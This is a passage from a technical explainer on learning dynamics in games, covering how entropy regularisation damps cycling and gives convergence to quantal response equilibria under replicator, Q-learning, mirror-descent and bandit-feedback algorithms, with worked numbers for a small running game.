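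The largest eigenvalue of a network, ρ(G), is at most the largest number of neighbours that any player has. Adding players to a sparse network therefore need not raise the temperature that guarantees a unique QRE. But if every player is connected to every other, ρ(G) is N − 1, so that temperature rises with the number of players. Leonte and colleagues relate the uniqueness condition to the expected number of neighbours in random networks.

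## Why does regularising the payoffs stop learning from cycling?

A monotone game has exactly one QRE at each positive temperature τ, but learning players may not reach it. In the running game at τ = 1, players who repeatedly jump to their softmax responses never converge. Multiplicative weights moves more gradually but still cycles. Its entropy regulariser is in the update rule, so it smooths each step but leaves the game and its cycles unchanged. Putting the regulariser in the payoffs instead changes the game and damps the cycles.

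### A regulariser in the update rule

Multiplicative weights belongs to a family of learning rules called follow the regularised leader. The player keeps a score y(a) for each action, equal to the total payoff the action would have earned so far, and plays the strategy x that maximises Σ x(a)y(a) − h(x). In continuous time, each score grows at the rate v(a), the action's current payoff.

If h is negative entropy, x(a) is proportional to exp(y(a)). The log-ratio log(x(a)/x(b)) therefore equals y(a) − y(b) and grows at the rate v(a) − v(b). Multiplying this rate by x(b) and adding up over b gives

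dx(a)/dt = x(a)(v(a) − v̄),

where v̄ is the player's average payoff. This is the general form of the replicator dynamics, in which an action becomes more common when it earns more than the average.

Increasing the weight on the penalty h does not stop the cycling. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm point out that rescaling h does not move the stationary points of the dynamics, because the scores keep accumulating while the penalty stays the same size. If both players double the weight on h, play follows the same path at half the speed.

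### Why play circles the equilibrium

Let r = log(p/(1 − p)) and s = log(q/(1 − q)) be the two players' log-odds of heads in the running game. Under the replicator dynamics,

dr/dt = 6q − 2 and ds/dt = 2 − 6p.

Suppose both players start with fair coins. Heads is the better action for the row player and tails for the column player, so p rises and q falls. When q reaches 1/3, the row player no longer has a reason to favour heads, but p is at its highest because the score for heads still contains all its past advantage. The column player keeps moving towards tails, and q falls well below 1/3 before p comes back down to 1/3. Each player overshoots because they respond to the sum of past incentives instead of the current one.

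The overshoot neither grows nor shrinks. Let x* be the equilibrium and let

L = Σ_i KL(x*_i‖x_i)

be the total divergence of the players' current strategies from it. Since log x(a) changes at the rate v(a) − v̄, each player's term in L changes at the rate Σ (x(a) − x*(a))v(a). For the row player this is 6(p − 1/3)(q − 1/3), and for the column player it is the negative of the same number, so L never changes. At the fair coins L is 0.113. It keeps that value forever, while p and q each swing between 0.144 and 0.570.

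With more than two actions, paths need not close up into simple loops. But Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that, in two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, almost every path of follow-the-regularised-leader still returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This property is called Poincaré recurrence.

The proof uses the differences between a player's scores, because adding a constant to every score does not change the strategy. These differences change at rates that depend on the opponent's strategy but not on the player's own, so the flow preserves volume. A set of starting points may stretch in one direction and contract in another, but its volume stays the same. This holds in every normal-form game and rules out an interior equilibrium that attracts all nearby paths, since a set of starting points around it would have to shrink to a point.

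Volume could also be preserved if the scores drifted off to infinity. To exclude this, Mertikopoulos and colleagues use the function

G = Σ_i [max_x (Σ x(a)y_i(a) − h_i(x)) − Σ x*_i(a)y_i(a)],

which equals L plus a constant when h is negative entropy. In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, G is constant along every path, and it would become infinite if any score difference did. The score differences therefore stay in a bounded region.

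Recurrence then follows from a theorem that Henri Poincaré published in 1890. The flow carries a small cloud of starting points to one image after one unit of time, another after two, and so on. These images all have the same volume and lie in the same bounded region, so at least two must overlap. If the images at times 5 and 12 overlap, for example, running the flow backwards for 5 units shows that the image at time 7 overlaps the original cloud, so some point of the cloud has returned to it.

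This result holds even when the players use different regularisers. With half the squared norm, if both players start by tossing fair coins, play in the running game follows a circle of radius 0.236 centred on (1/3, 1/3). Recurrence also holds in networks of zero-sum games and when any player's payoffs are rescaled. Perolat and colleagues extended the result to monotone games in which players move in turn and have hidden information, again assuming an interior equilibrium.

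If a zero-sum game has no interior equilibrium, G falls as the players abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses. Play then keeps moving among the remaining actions, unless the only equilibrium is pure, in which case it converges.

The guarantee for average play still holds. In continuous time, a player who starts from the uniform strategy has total regret of at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of h, which is log 2 for entropy with two actions. The exploitability of the average strategies in the running game is therefore at most 1.386/t after time t. As Mertikopoulos and colleagues stress, rules that converge, cycle or behave chaotically can all have low regret, so a regret bound cannot show whether play settles.

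### A regulariser in the payoffs

Now let the players subtract τ times negative entropy from their payoffs as well. The marginal payoff of action a becomes v(a) − τ(log x(a) + 1), and the log-odds in the running game follow

dr/dt = 6q − 2 − τr and ds/dt = 2 − 6p − τs.

The new terms pull each player's log-odds back towards zero, and the pull grows with their distance from zero. For the row player to keep playing heads 90% of the time, the expected payoff of heads must stay 2.2τ above that of tails, and for 99% it must stay 4.6τ above. Play stops changing when r = (6q − 2)/τ and s = (2 − 6p)/τ, which are the softmax conditions for a QRE.

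The same equations can be read as a form of forgetting. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, solve them for the current log-odds. For the row player, the solution is

r(t) = exp(−τt)r(0) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(−τ(t − u))(6q(u) − 2) du.

Entropy regularisation makes past payoff gaps count for less over time, whereas without it they all count in full. A gap from a time 1/τ ago counts for only 37% of its original size, and at τ = 1, a gap from five time units ago counts for less than 1%. The row player therefore soon loses the outdated preference for heads that caused the overshoot.

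A common reinforcement-learning rule, Q-learning, forgets in this way without mentioning entropy. Leonardos and colleagues study a version in which a player keeps an estimate e(a) of each action's value and plays softmax of e(a)/τ. Each new payoff moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards it:

e(a) ← e(a) + η(v(a) − e(a)).

In continuous time, e(a) changes at the rate η(v(a) − e(a)). The log-ratio log(x(a)/x(b)) equals (e(a) − e(b))/τ, so it changes at the rate

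(η/τ)[v(a) − v(b) − τ log(x(a)/x(b))].

The factor η/τ only sets the speed. Choosing the unit of time to remove it and converting back to probabilities gives the Q-learning dynamics,

dx(a)/dt = x(a)[v(a) − v̄ − τ(log x(a) + S(x))].

The derivation assumes that players act many times between changes of strategy, so that they have good information about every action's payoff.

The τ term raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones. Geng and colleagues compare it to mutation, which keeps rare types in a population from dying out, and the rest of the equation to natural selection.

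Hussain and colleagues use an equivalent description, in which the Q-learning dynamics are the replicator dynamics of the game with entropy added to its payoffs. The update rule is the same, but an action's payoff now depends on how often the player already uses it, so the proof that volume is preserved no longer applies.

### Spiralling inwards

Close to an equilibrium, the motion is approximately linear, and the eigenvalues of its matrix describe it. Small changes in r and s change q and p by q(1 − q) and p(1 − p) times as much, so the matrix for the running game is

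| | Effect of r | Effect of s |
|---|---|---|
| On dr/dt | −τ | 6q(1 − q) |
| On ds/dt | −6p(1 − p) | −τ |

Its eigenvalues are −τ ± iω, where ω = 6√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). The imaginary part, ω, is the speed at which play circles the equilibrium. The real part, −τ, is the rate at which play moves away from the equilibrium, so play moves towards it when τ is positive.

| τ | Eigenvalues | Time for one turn | Distance left after one turn | Exploitability of the QRE |
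|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.33i | 4.71 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 ± 1.33i | 4.71 | 62% | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 ± 1.35i | 4.65 | 10% | 0.206 |
| 1 | −1 ± 1.39i | 4.54 | 1% | 0.311 |

The players still chase each other at almost the same speed whatever the temperature, but entropy makes each turn smaller than the last. A higher temperature shrinks the turns faster but gives a less accurate equilibrium. At τ = 0.1, the cycle takes about ten turns to shrink as much as it does in one turn at τ = 1, but the QRE that play approaches is much closer to the Nash equilibrium.

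In other games, a small amount of entropy may not be enough to make a QRE attract nearby play. Geng and colleagues show that entropy subtracts τ from each eigenvalue of the matrix that describes how changes in strategy feed back through the original payoffs. A QRE attracts nearby play at an exponential rate if and only if τ is larger than the greatest real part of the original eigenvalues. In the running game these real parts are zero, so any positive τ works. In the coordination game where both players earn 1 for matching, the eigenvalues at the random equilibrium are 1/2 and −1/2, so that equilibrium attracts play only when τ is above 1/2. The two other QREs exist when τ is below 1/2.

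Entropy also shrinks volume, at a rate of τ for each independent log-ratio. The running game has two, so the area of a set of starting points shrinks at a rate of 2τ. At τ = 1, 13.5% of the area is left after one unit of time.

In a game with two players and two actions each, learning cannot cycle if the flow shrinks areas, even if the game is not zero-sum. A cycle would be a closed loop in the plane, and the flow would carry the region inside it onto itself, so the region's area could not shrink. This argument fails with more players or actions because a set of starting points can shrink onto a loop, which has no volume. Showing that play converges in larger games requires a function that falls as play proceeds, except at equilibrium.

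### Convergence from any starting point

The divergence L, which stays constant without entropy, is such a function when the payoffs include entropy. Let x* now be the QRE. As before, each player's term in L changes at the rate Σ (x(a) − x*(a)) times the payoff of a, but this payoff is now v(a) − τ log x(a). Substituting the QRE condition, as in the proof that a monotone game has only one QRE, gives

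dL/dt = M(x, x*) − τ Σ_i [KL(x*_i‖x_i) + KL(x_i‖x*_i)],

where M is the quantity that defines a monotone game.

In a monotone game, M is never positive. The first divergence in the bracket adds up to L and the second is never negative, so dL/dt is at most −τL, and hence

L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−τt).

Perolat and colleagues proved this exponential rate for monotone games, including those with hidden information, where L weights the divergence at each decision by how likely the player's own equilibrium strategy is to lead there. The rate holds from any interior starting point.

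In the running game at τ = 1, L starts at 0.076 at the fair coins, and the bound guarantees it is at most 0.0005 five time units later. The true value is a few millionths. Near equilibrium the two divergences in the bracket are almost equal, so L falls at a rate close to 2τ. This agrees with the eigenvalues, because L is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from equilibrium.

The regulariser in the update rule need not be entropy. Perolat and colleagues show that, in a normal-form zero-sum game, G falls at a rate of at least τL for any regulariser allowed in follow-the-regularised-leader. They derive the exponential rate only for entropy, where G and L differ by a constant.

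If the reference policy in the running game is the Nash equilibrium instead of the uniform strategy, play spirals into that equilibrium with no loss of accuracy. Choosing this reference requires knowing the equilibrium already, but Perolat and colleagues use the same idea when they update the reference during learning.

Garrido-Merchán instead argues that entropy stabilises learning because the softmax response map is a contraction at high enough temperatures. In the running game, the map is not a contraction at τ = 1, yet the Q-learning dynamics converge there and at every lower positive temperature, so this can't be the whole explanation. But Garrido-Merchán is right that the effect has nothing to do with exploration in the sense of gathering information, because the players in these equations already know what every action would earn.

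### Networks of players

Leonardos and colleagues proved that the Q-learning dynamics converge exponentially from any interior starting point in the same weighted zero-sum networks where they showed the QRE is unique. In such a network, the players' payoffs sum to zero once each player's payoffs are multiplied by some positive weight w_i. For example, doubling only the row player's payoffs in the running game keeps it weighted zero-sum, with weights of 1/2 and 1. Every player must also have a positive temperature τ_i, but the temperatures can differ.

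The proof weights each player's divergence by w_i. The terms that come from the original payoffs then cancel, leaving

d/dt Σ_i w_i KL(x*_i‖x_i) = −Σ_i w_iτ_i [KL(x*_i‖x_i) + KL(x_i‖x*_i)].

The weighted divergence therefore falls at a rate of at least the lowest temperature, however many players there are.

In a two-player game, a positive temperature for only one player may be enough to stop the cycling. In a variant of matching pennies, Leonardos and colleagues found that play cycled when neither player had an entropy term and converged when one did. If only the row player has an entropy bonus in the running game, the equilibrium for τ below 2.89 has p = 1/3 and q = 1/3 − 0.116τ. The value of p is fixed because the column player must be indifferent. At τ = 1, the eigenvalues have a real part of −1/2, so the damping is half as strong as when both players have the bonus. Above τ = 2.89,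 the column player stops showing heads.

In larger networks, regularising only some players' payoffs may not be enough to make every run reach the same equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues simulated a chain of seven players, each trying to match the next player and mismatch the previous one, with an extra player at each end who had only one action. This game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. Without entropy, the odd-numbered players settled on the same action in all 100 runs, but the even-numbered players ended with different mixtures. When only the first three players had positive temperatures, the final mixtures of players 4 and 6 still varied between runs. When all seven had positive temperatures, every run reached the same QRE.

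Hussain and colleagues relaxed the zero-sum condition. Suppose a game is close to a zero-sum network game, in that what any player can gain by switching strategies differs by less than δ between the two games. With N players, this difference adds at most Nδ to dL/dt, where L is the divergence from the QRE of the zero-sum game. L therefore eventually falls to Nδ/τ or below, where τ is the lowest temperature, although play may not converge within that region.

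The bound can be too loose to be useful. If the row player's prize in the running game rises from 3 to 3.1, then δ is about 0.1, and at τ = 1 the bound is 0.2. The fair coins have a divergence of only 0.076, so the bound does not guarantee any progress from there. Play still converges in the changed game, because the game has two players with two actions each and so the area argument applies.

### Stochastic fictitious play

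The learning rules so far keep scores of payoffs, whereas players in fictitious play respond to how often their opponents have chosen each action. In 1993, Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps introduced a stochastic version in which a new random shock changes each player's payoffs every round before the player chooses. The shocks make the choice probabilities continuous in the observed frequencies, so the probabilities converge if the frequencies do.

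After t rounds, the next observation changes each frequency by 1/(t + 1) of the difference between the new action and the old frequency. Let x be a player's recorded frequencies and Q(v) the player's choice probabilities given the opponents' record. The expected change is (Q(v) − x)/(t + 1), so after a change of time scale the frequencies follow

dx/dt = Q(v) − x.

Hofbauer and Sandholm call this the perturbed best response dynamic. Its stationary points are quantal response equilibria (QREs), or logit QREs if the shocks have the extreme-value distribution. At each step, the frequencies move only a small fraction of the way to the players' softmax responses, and that fraction shrinks over time.

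For two-player zero-sum games, a suitable Lyapunov function is F, the total that the players could gain in the regularised game by switching from x to Q(v). In the running game with τ = 1, each player could gain 0.120 when both flip fair coins, so F is 0.240.

F falls because each player moves towards a best response. Regularised payoff is concave in a player's own strategy, so moving a small fraction of the way to the best response captures at least that fraction of the available gain. Each player's movement also changes how much the other can gain, but in a zero-sum game these two changes are equal and opposite. They cancel, so dF/dt ≤ −F.

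One unit of time on this scale multiplies the number of rounds by e, so the bound on F shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. In the running game, the eigenvalues at the QRE are −1 ± iω/τ. A lower temperature makes the frequencies rotate around the QRE faster but does not reduce the damping, whereas it does in the Q-learning dynamics. These rates describe only the expected motion. The players' random actions add an error that shrinks more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

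Randomness also means that the learning process may not converge even when the differential equation does. Hofbauer and Sandholm describe a flow that moves clockwise round a circle and stops at a single point. Every path of the flow ends there, but small shocks can keep pushing a learner past that point and round the circle again. In a zero-sum game, the Lyapunov function rules this out because, after a shock, its value falls as the learner moves back to equilibrium.

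Their convergence theorem covers four classes of games. It assumes that shocks are independent across rounds and players, that each player's shocks have the same strictly positive density in every round, and that choice probabilities vary smoothly with payoffs. The results in the table hold with probability one.

| Games | Additional conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum games | None | Frequencies converge to the only equilibrium |
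| Symmetric two-player games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy | Players come from one group and share one record | Frequencies converge to the only equilibrium |
| Potential games, with any number of players | The distribution of shocks is smooth enough | Frequencies approach a connected set of equilibria |
| Supermodular games, with any number of players | There is only one equilibrium, or the frequencies have at most two dimensions | Frequencies converge to an equilibrium |

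A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it earns more against any slightly different strategy than the different strategy earns against itself. Suppose two drivers each earn 1 if they take different roads and nothing otherwise. If all drivers come from one group and share one record, choosing each road half the time is evolutionarily stable, and the frequencies converge to it.

In a potential game, all players have the same payoffs, apart from differences that don't affect their incentives. The Lyapunov function is the common payoff minus the players' penalties, and it rises over time. If no equilibrium is on the borderline between stable and unstable, the frequencies converge to a single stable equilibrium. The drivers' game is also a potential game. If each driver has a separate record and the temperature is below 1/2, the equilibrium in which both choose at random is unstable, and the drivers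 learn to take different roads most of the time.

A supermodular game has ordered actions, such as levels of effort, and moving to a higher action becomes more attractive when other players choose higher actions. For these games, Hofbauer and Sandholm used an ordering argument instead of a Lyapunov function. They showed that if one path of the differential equation starts with higher actions than another, it stays higher, and that almost all paths of a system with this property converge.

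The exceptional paths can cycle. In one example, at least five players stand in a ring and each wants to match the next. If the shocks are small enough, a measure-zero set of starting points leads to a permanent cycle. Hofbauer and Sandholm could not rule out that a learning process subject to random shocks would end up near such a cycle, so the theorem requires the extra conditions for this class.

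The supermodular result also depends on the noise coming from random shocks. Under some penalties, but under no distribution of shocks, raising the payoffs of higher actions can make a player choose lower ones more often, and the paths may then lose their ordering. Entropy avoids this problem because extreme-value shocks produce the same choices.

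## How fast do step-by-step algorithms converge?

In the differential equations, players react to each other continuously. An algorithm moves in steps of size η and recomputes payoffs only between steps, so each player responds to the opponent's previous strategy. When play circles an equilibrium, this delay pushes the players away from it. The algorithm converges only if regularisation pulls them in faster than the delay pushes them out, which limits how large η can be.

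### The longest safe step

Plain multiplicative weights, with both players updating at once, spirals outwards in the running game at every step size. Let D be the total divergence Σ_i KL(x*_i‖x_i) of the current strategies from the Nash equilibrium x*. In one round, each player's term changes by

KL(x_t‖x_{t+1}) + η Σ (x_t(a) − x*(a))v_t(a).

The second parts cancel between the two players, as they do in continuous time. The first parts remain and are positive whenever a player moves, so D rises every round. Starting from fair coins with η = 0.1, D rises from 0.113 to 0.116 in the first round.

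Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the players' distance from it by √(1 + 1.78η²), where η is the step size. This factor is greater than 1 for any η > 0, so shorter steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. With η = 0.1, a full turn takes 47 rounds and leaves the players 52% further from the equilibrium. With η = 0.01, a full turn takes 471 rounds and adds only 4%.

With an entropy bonus in the payoffs, the log-odds of heads become

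r ← r + η(6q − 2 − τr) and s ← s + η(2 − 6p − τs).

Near the QRE, each round now multiplies the distance by √((1 − ητ)² + η²ω²), where ω is the speed at which play circles in continuous time. This factor is below one only if

η < 2τ/(τ² + ω²),

which is about 0.69 at τ = 1 and 0.11 at τ = 0.1. The inward pull is proportional to η and the outward push to η², so short enough steps always converge locally. With η = 1 at τ = 1, the old log-odds cancel out of the update, and each player jumps straight to the softmax response. That is the procedure that failed to converge in this game.

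The best step size is half the limit. With it, the players need 11 rounds to reduce the distance to equilibrium tenfold at τ = 1, and about 820 rounds at τ = 0.1. A low temperature weakens the pull and also forces the players to take shorter steps, so the number of rounds grows roughly as 1/τ².

### Magnetic mirror descent

A local calculation doesn't guarantee convergence from a distant starting point. Sokota and colleagues proved such a guarantee for an algorithm they call magnetic mirror descent. In each round, every player chooses the strategy x that maximises

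Σ x(a)v_t(a) − τ KL(x‖ρ) − (1/η) KL(x‖x_t).

The first penalty pulls the player towards a fixed reference policy ρ, called the "magnet". The second discourages large changes from the current strategy x_t. This second penalty is zero once the strategy stops changing, so it affects the path and speed of convergence but not the limit. The limit depends on ρ and is a QRE if ρ is uniform.

The maximiser has a closed form:

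x_{t+1}(a) ∝ [x_t(a) ρ(a)^{ητ} exp(ηv_t(a))]^{1/(1+ητ)}.

In the running game with τ = 1, η = 0.1 and a uniform magnet, both players start with fair coins. Heads then earns the row player 1 and tails earns nothing. The factors for x_t and ρ are the same for both actions, so heads is exp(0.1/1.1) = 1.095 times as likely as tails in the next round, and p = 0.523. The same calculation for the column player gives q = 0.477. After a second round, p = 0.540 and q = 0.454, compared with 0.546 and 0.446 under plain multiplicative weights.

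The log-odds follow r ← (r + η(6q − 2))/(1 + ητ). This is the earlier regularised update with a step of η/(1 + ητ) instead of η, and Sokota and colleagues prove this equivalence in general. The magnetic form remains stable at larger values of η because dividing the old log-odds by 1 + ητ never reverses their sign. In the running game at τ = 1, it converges locally for η up to about 2.2.

For two-player zero-sum games, the theorem guarantees that the total divergence from the QRE shrinks by a factor of at least 1/(1 + ητ) per round, provided that

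η ≤ τ/L²,

where L is the largest payoff in absolute value. In the running game L is 3, so the largest guaranteed step at τ = 1 is 1/9. In the first round of the example, the divergence falls from 0.076 to 0.064, a drop of 16% where the theorem promises 9%.

The proof starts from an imaginary update in which players respond to the payoffs at their new strategies. Let D_t now be the total divergence from the QRE x*, and add up all divergences over the players. Because each new strategy maximises the penalised payoff and the game is monotone, the imaginary update would satisfy

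(1 + ητ)D_{t+1} ≤ D_t − KL(x_{t+1}‖x_t) − ητ KL(x_{t+1}‖x*).

The players actually respond to the payoffs at their old strategies. Suppose they move a distance d in this round and end at a distance e from the QRE, where distance is the sum of absolute differences in probability. The outdated payoffs then add at most ηLde to the right-hand side, which is at most d²/2 + η²L²e²/2. By Pinsker's inequality, half the squared distance between two strategies is at most their divergence, so the first term is at most KL(x_{t+1}‖x_t) and the second is at most η²L² KL(x_{t+1}‖x*). The two negative terms offset both as long as η²L² ≤ ητ, which is the theorem's condition on the step size.

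### Looking ahead

The imaginary update in that proof has no step-size problem at all. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, analyse a version of it:

x_{t+1}(a) ∝ x_t(a)^{1−ητ} exp(ηv_{t+1}(a)).

The implicit update shrinks the divergence by a factor of 1 − ητ per round for any η up to 1/τ. At η = 1/τ it reaches the QRE in one round, but only because the formula then becomes the QRE condition. Nobody can compute the step without first solving the game, since v_{t+1} depends on strategies that the players have yet to choose.

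Cen and colleagues therefore approximate v_{t+1}. In their predictive update, both players take a trial step using the current payoffs, compute the payoffs at the trial strategies, then take the real step from their original strategies using those payoffs. From fair coins at τ = 1 and η = 0.1, the trial step leads to p = 0.525 and q = 0.475. At those strategies, heads gives the row player 0.85 more than tails, instead of 1 more, and gives the column player 1.15 less. The real step leads to p = 0.521 and q = 0.471. The row player's real step already allows for the column player's move towards tails, which counteracts the overshoot.

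The predictive update needs two payoff calculations per round. The optimistic update needs only one, because its trial step reuses the payoffs from the previous round's trial strategies. Cen and colleagues prove that both methods shrink the divergence by a factor of 1 − ητ per round, provided η is at most 1/(τ + 2L) for the predictive update and at most the smaller of 1/(2τ + 2L) and 1/(4L) for the optimistic update. These limits barely change as τ falls, whereas the limit for magnetic mirror descent falls in proportion to τ.

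The table gives the number of rounds that guarantee a thousandfold reduction in divergence in the running game, using the largest step size that each theorem allows.

| Method | Payoff calculations per round | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 1 | 66 | 6,220 | 622,000 |
| Predictive update | 2 | 45 | 418 | 4,150 |
| Optimistic update | 1 | 80 | 826 | 8,290 |

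Each tenfold drop in temperature multiplies the figures in the first row by about 100 and those in the other rows by about 10. The predictive and optimistic methods are nearly equal when measured by payoff calculations instead of rounds. The figures also depend on how one writes the game's payoffs. Subtracting 1 from all four payoffs doesn't change any player's updates, but it lowers L from 3 to 2, which cuts the 6,220 rounds to 2,770.

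The predictive update can take longer steps because looking ahead damps the rotation. At τ = 0.1 and η = 0.164, the plain regularised update moves away from the QRE, but the predictive update reduces the divergence near it by about 8% per round. Some of that damping remains without regularisation. At τ = 0 and η = 1/6, the predictive update still reduces the divergence by about 5% per round near the Nash equilibrium.

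Without regularisation, the rate depends on the game. The damping from looking ahead is roughly η²ω², and ω goes to zero as the equilibrium approaches the boundary of the simplex. *Breaking $1/\varepsilon$ Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games* (Su, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2025) proves a strong version of this for games in which the players choose quantum states instead of probability distributions. For any number of rounds T, there is a small game in which the unregularised optimistic method still has an exploitability above a fixed constant at some round after T. With a fixed entropy bonus, a related method converges to the QRE exponentially fast in every such game.

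### Why the number of actions hardly matters

To bring the divergence below ε from a uniform start, the predictive and optimistic updates need at most about

(1/(ητ)) log((log m + log n)/ε)

rounds, where m and n are the players' numbers of actions. Going from two actions each to a million each raises this count by only 41% at ε = 0.001, if L and τ stay the same.

The starting point has little effect on the number of steps, because a uniform strategy over n actions has a divergence of at most log n from any other strategy, and the step count depends only on the logarithm of that divergence. The step limit doesn't depend on the number of actions. When the opponent shifts probability between actions, no payoff changes by more than L times the total shift, however many actions there are. This bound matches the way Kullback-Leibler divergence measures distance, whereas step limits based on Euclidean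 distance can shrink as the number of actions grows.

Each round still takes more computation in a larger game because the players have more payoffs to calculate. Cen and colleagues also prove that, for every action, the ratio of its current probability to its equilibrium probability converges to one at an exponential rate. Without this result, the divergence could be small while a rare action's probability was wrong by a large factor. In a test with 100 actions per player and random payoffs between −1 and 1, both methods converged exponentially at τ = 0.01, with almost identical curves.

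### Tests on Diplomacy and small poker games

Sokota and colleagues compared all three methods on four games taken from Diplomacy, a board game in which players move simultaneously. Each game was a single turn of a two-player variant. The payoffs came from an existing program that evaluates positions and were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two games had 50 actions per player, one had 35 for one player and 43 for the other, and the smallest had four per player. Each method used the largest step its theorem allowed, and all three converged exponentially to the QRE, faster at higher temperatures.

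Magnetic mirror descent was the fastest of the three methods, even though the limits above allow it a step of only 0.1 when payoffs are at most 1 and τ = 0.1, compared with 0.48 for the predictive update. Those limits come from a January 2023 revision of Cen and colleagues' paper, so the experiments may have used shorter steps for the other two methods. All three also converged faster with steps longer than the theory allows, so the comparison reflects their guarantees more than the best speed each can reach.

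The other tests used games that unfold over several moves with hidden information. Game size here is the number of possible histories before the end of the game, leaving out chance events.

| Game | Histories | Measure of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 54 | Divergence from the QRE | Exponential convergence |
| Dark Hex on a 2×2 board | 471 | Divergence from the QRE | Exponential convergence |
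| Liar's dice with four-sided dice | 8,176 | Exploitability in the regularised game | Exponential convergence |
| Leduc poker (six cards) | 9,300 | Exploitability in the regularised game | Exponential convergence |

The measure changes for the two larger games because the standard software could not compute their QREs, so there was no exact answer to compare against.

### Noisy payoffs

All these results assume that players learn exactly what each action would earn against the opponent's mixed strategy. If the payoffs they learn contain random noise and the step size stays fixed, the strategies never settle on a point. Lotidis and colleagues found that their behaviour then depends on the type of game. In their simplest zero-sum example, the mean squared distance from equilibrium grows in proportion to time, and the average time for play to get closer to equilibrium than it started is infinite.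 In a strongly monotone example, play keeps fluctuating but mostly stays near the equilibrium, within a region whose size depends on the noise.

An entropy bonus makes a zero-sum game strongly monotone. As a result, if errors in the running game's payoff gaps have variance σ², they keep play at a mean squared distance from the QRE roughly proportional to ησ²/τ. Shorter steps reduce the fluctuations but also slow the approach, so an algorithm that has to reach the QRE must shorten its steps as it goes.

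Under bandit feedback, each player sees only the payoff of the action they took and not the opponent's action. Players usually estimate the payoffs of all their actions by dividing the observed payoff by the probability of the action taken and recording zero for the others. This estimate is right on average, because an action taken one time in a hundred has its payoff multiplied by a hundred when it is taken. But this multiplication also means that the estimate's variance has no upper limit as the probability goes to zero.

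Fiegel and colleagues proved how quickly players can still approach the QRE. Their algorithm pulls each strategy slightly towards the uniform one, samples an action, and applies multiplicative weights to the estimated payoffs, with steps that shrink as η_t = 2/(τ(t + 1)). For payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected divergence from the QRE after t rounds is at most

2(m + n)/(τ²t).

Rescaling the running game to that range changes τ from 1 to 0.25 and makes the bound 128/t. Bringing the divergence below 0.001 could then take 128,000 rounds, whereas magnetic mirror descent with exact payoffs needs at most 42. Each further tenfold reduction in the divergence adds 22 rounds with exact payoffs, but multiplies the number of rounds by ten under this bound. The number of actions now matters too, because players learn about an action only by taking it.

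Sokota and colleagues also ran the Diplomacy games with bandit feedback, dividing each method's largest step by 10√t. None of the methods had a guarantee in this setting, but over 30 runs all three moved towards the QRE. Replacing the raw estimates with a running average of each action's payoffs made magnetic mirror descent faster, even though the average is biased while the opponent keeps changing strategy.

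### The price of converging with bandit feedback

Fiegel and colleagues were mainly interested in the Nash equilibrium, which adds another trade-off in choosing τ. A larger τ makes the QRE proportionally more exploitable, but it also brings the players closer to the QRE, since their remaining distance from it is of order 1/(τ√t). The sum of these two errors is smallest when τ is of order t^(−1/4), which gives an exploitability of the same order. Average strategies can achieve t^(−1/2). Reducing exploitability tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many rounds for average strategies and 10,000 times as many for the last iterate.

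Fiegel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can close this gap by considering two games whose payoffs differ by an unknown amount of order ε. In both games, the opponent's equilibrium strategy is to flip a fair coin, and each of the learner's actions then earns 1/2. The learner can tell the games apart only when the opponent deviates from the fair coin by some δ, and the payoffs then differ by 4δε. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 1/(δε)² rounds.

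If the opponent could deviate freely from equilibrium, the learner would need about 1/ε² rounds. If the opponent's strategy has to converge at the same rate as the learner's, it can deviate only by about ε, and the learner needs about 1/ε⁴ rounds. Rare but large deviations reduce this to about 1/ε³. The opponent can play far from equilibrium in a fraction ε of rounds while keeping the average exploitability of order ε. Expected exploitability then falls as t^(−1/3), but the strategies played in some rounds are highly exploitable.

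The 2025 algorithm reached the t^(−1/4) rate only near a final round chosen in advance, because τ depended on that choice. Letting τ fall over time would avoid this, but the authors could not prove that the entropy version then converges. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, solved the problem by replacing entropy with the logarithmic barrier in both the payoffs and the update rule. With high probability, their bound holds at every round and is of order t^(−1/4) up to logarithmic factors. The players do not need to communicate. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues did not compute the constants, which they expect to be large in theory.

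The barrier helps because it limits how far one lucky result can move a strategy. Suppose a player takes an action that has a probability of 0.01 and earns 1, so its estimated payoff is 1/0.01 = 100. In a two-action game with η = 0.1, multiplicative weights adds 10 to the action's log-odds, which raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.996. The same step with the logarithmic barrier raises it only to 0.011. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same regulariser to obtain the t^(−1/4) rate in games that move between states.

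The lower bound assumes that players don't see each other's actions. If they do, they can estimate the whole payoff matrix, and the learner can tell the two games apart even if the opponent never deviates from equilibrium. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) proves that the last iterate can then reach an exploitability of order √(n/t) with n actions per player, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better with this feedback, so requiring the current strategies to converge barely slows learning when players see each other's actions.

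## When does learning fail to settle despite regularisation?

Every finite game has a QRE at each positive temperature, but players who learn step by step may never reach one. The convergence proofs cover special classes, such as two-player zero-sum games and games in which all players share the same payoffs. No proof could cover every game, because of a 2003 theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, cited by Leonte and colleagues. It shows that no learning rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game if each player's rule ignores the other players' payoffs. A 2023 result extends this, for a wide class of rules, to approximate Nash equilibria, which include QREs at low temperatures.

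### Jordan's three-player game

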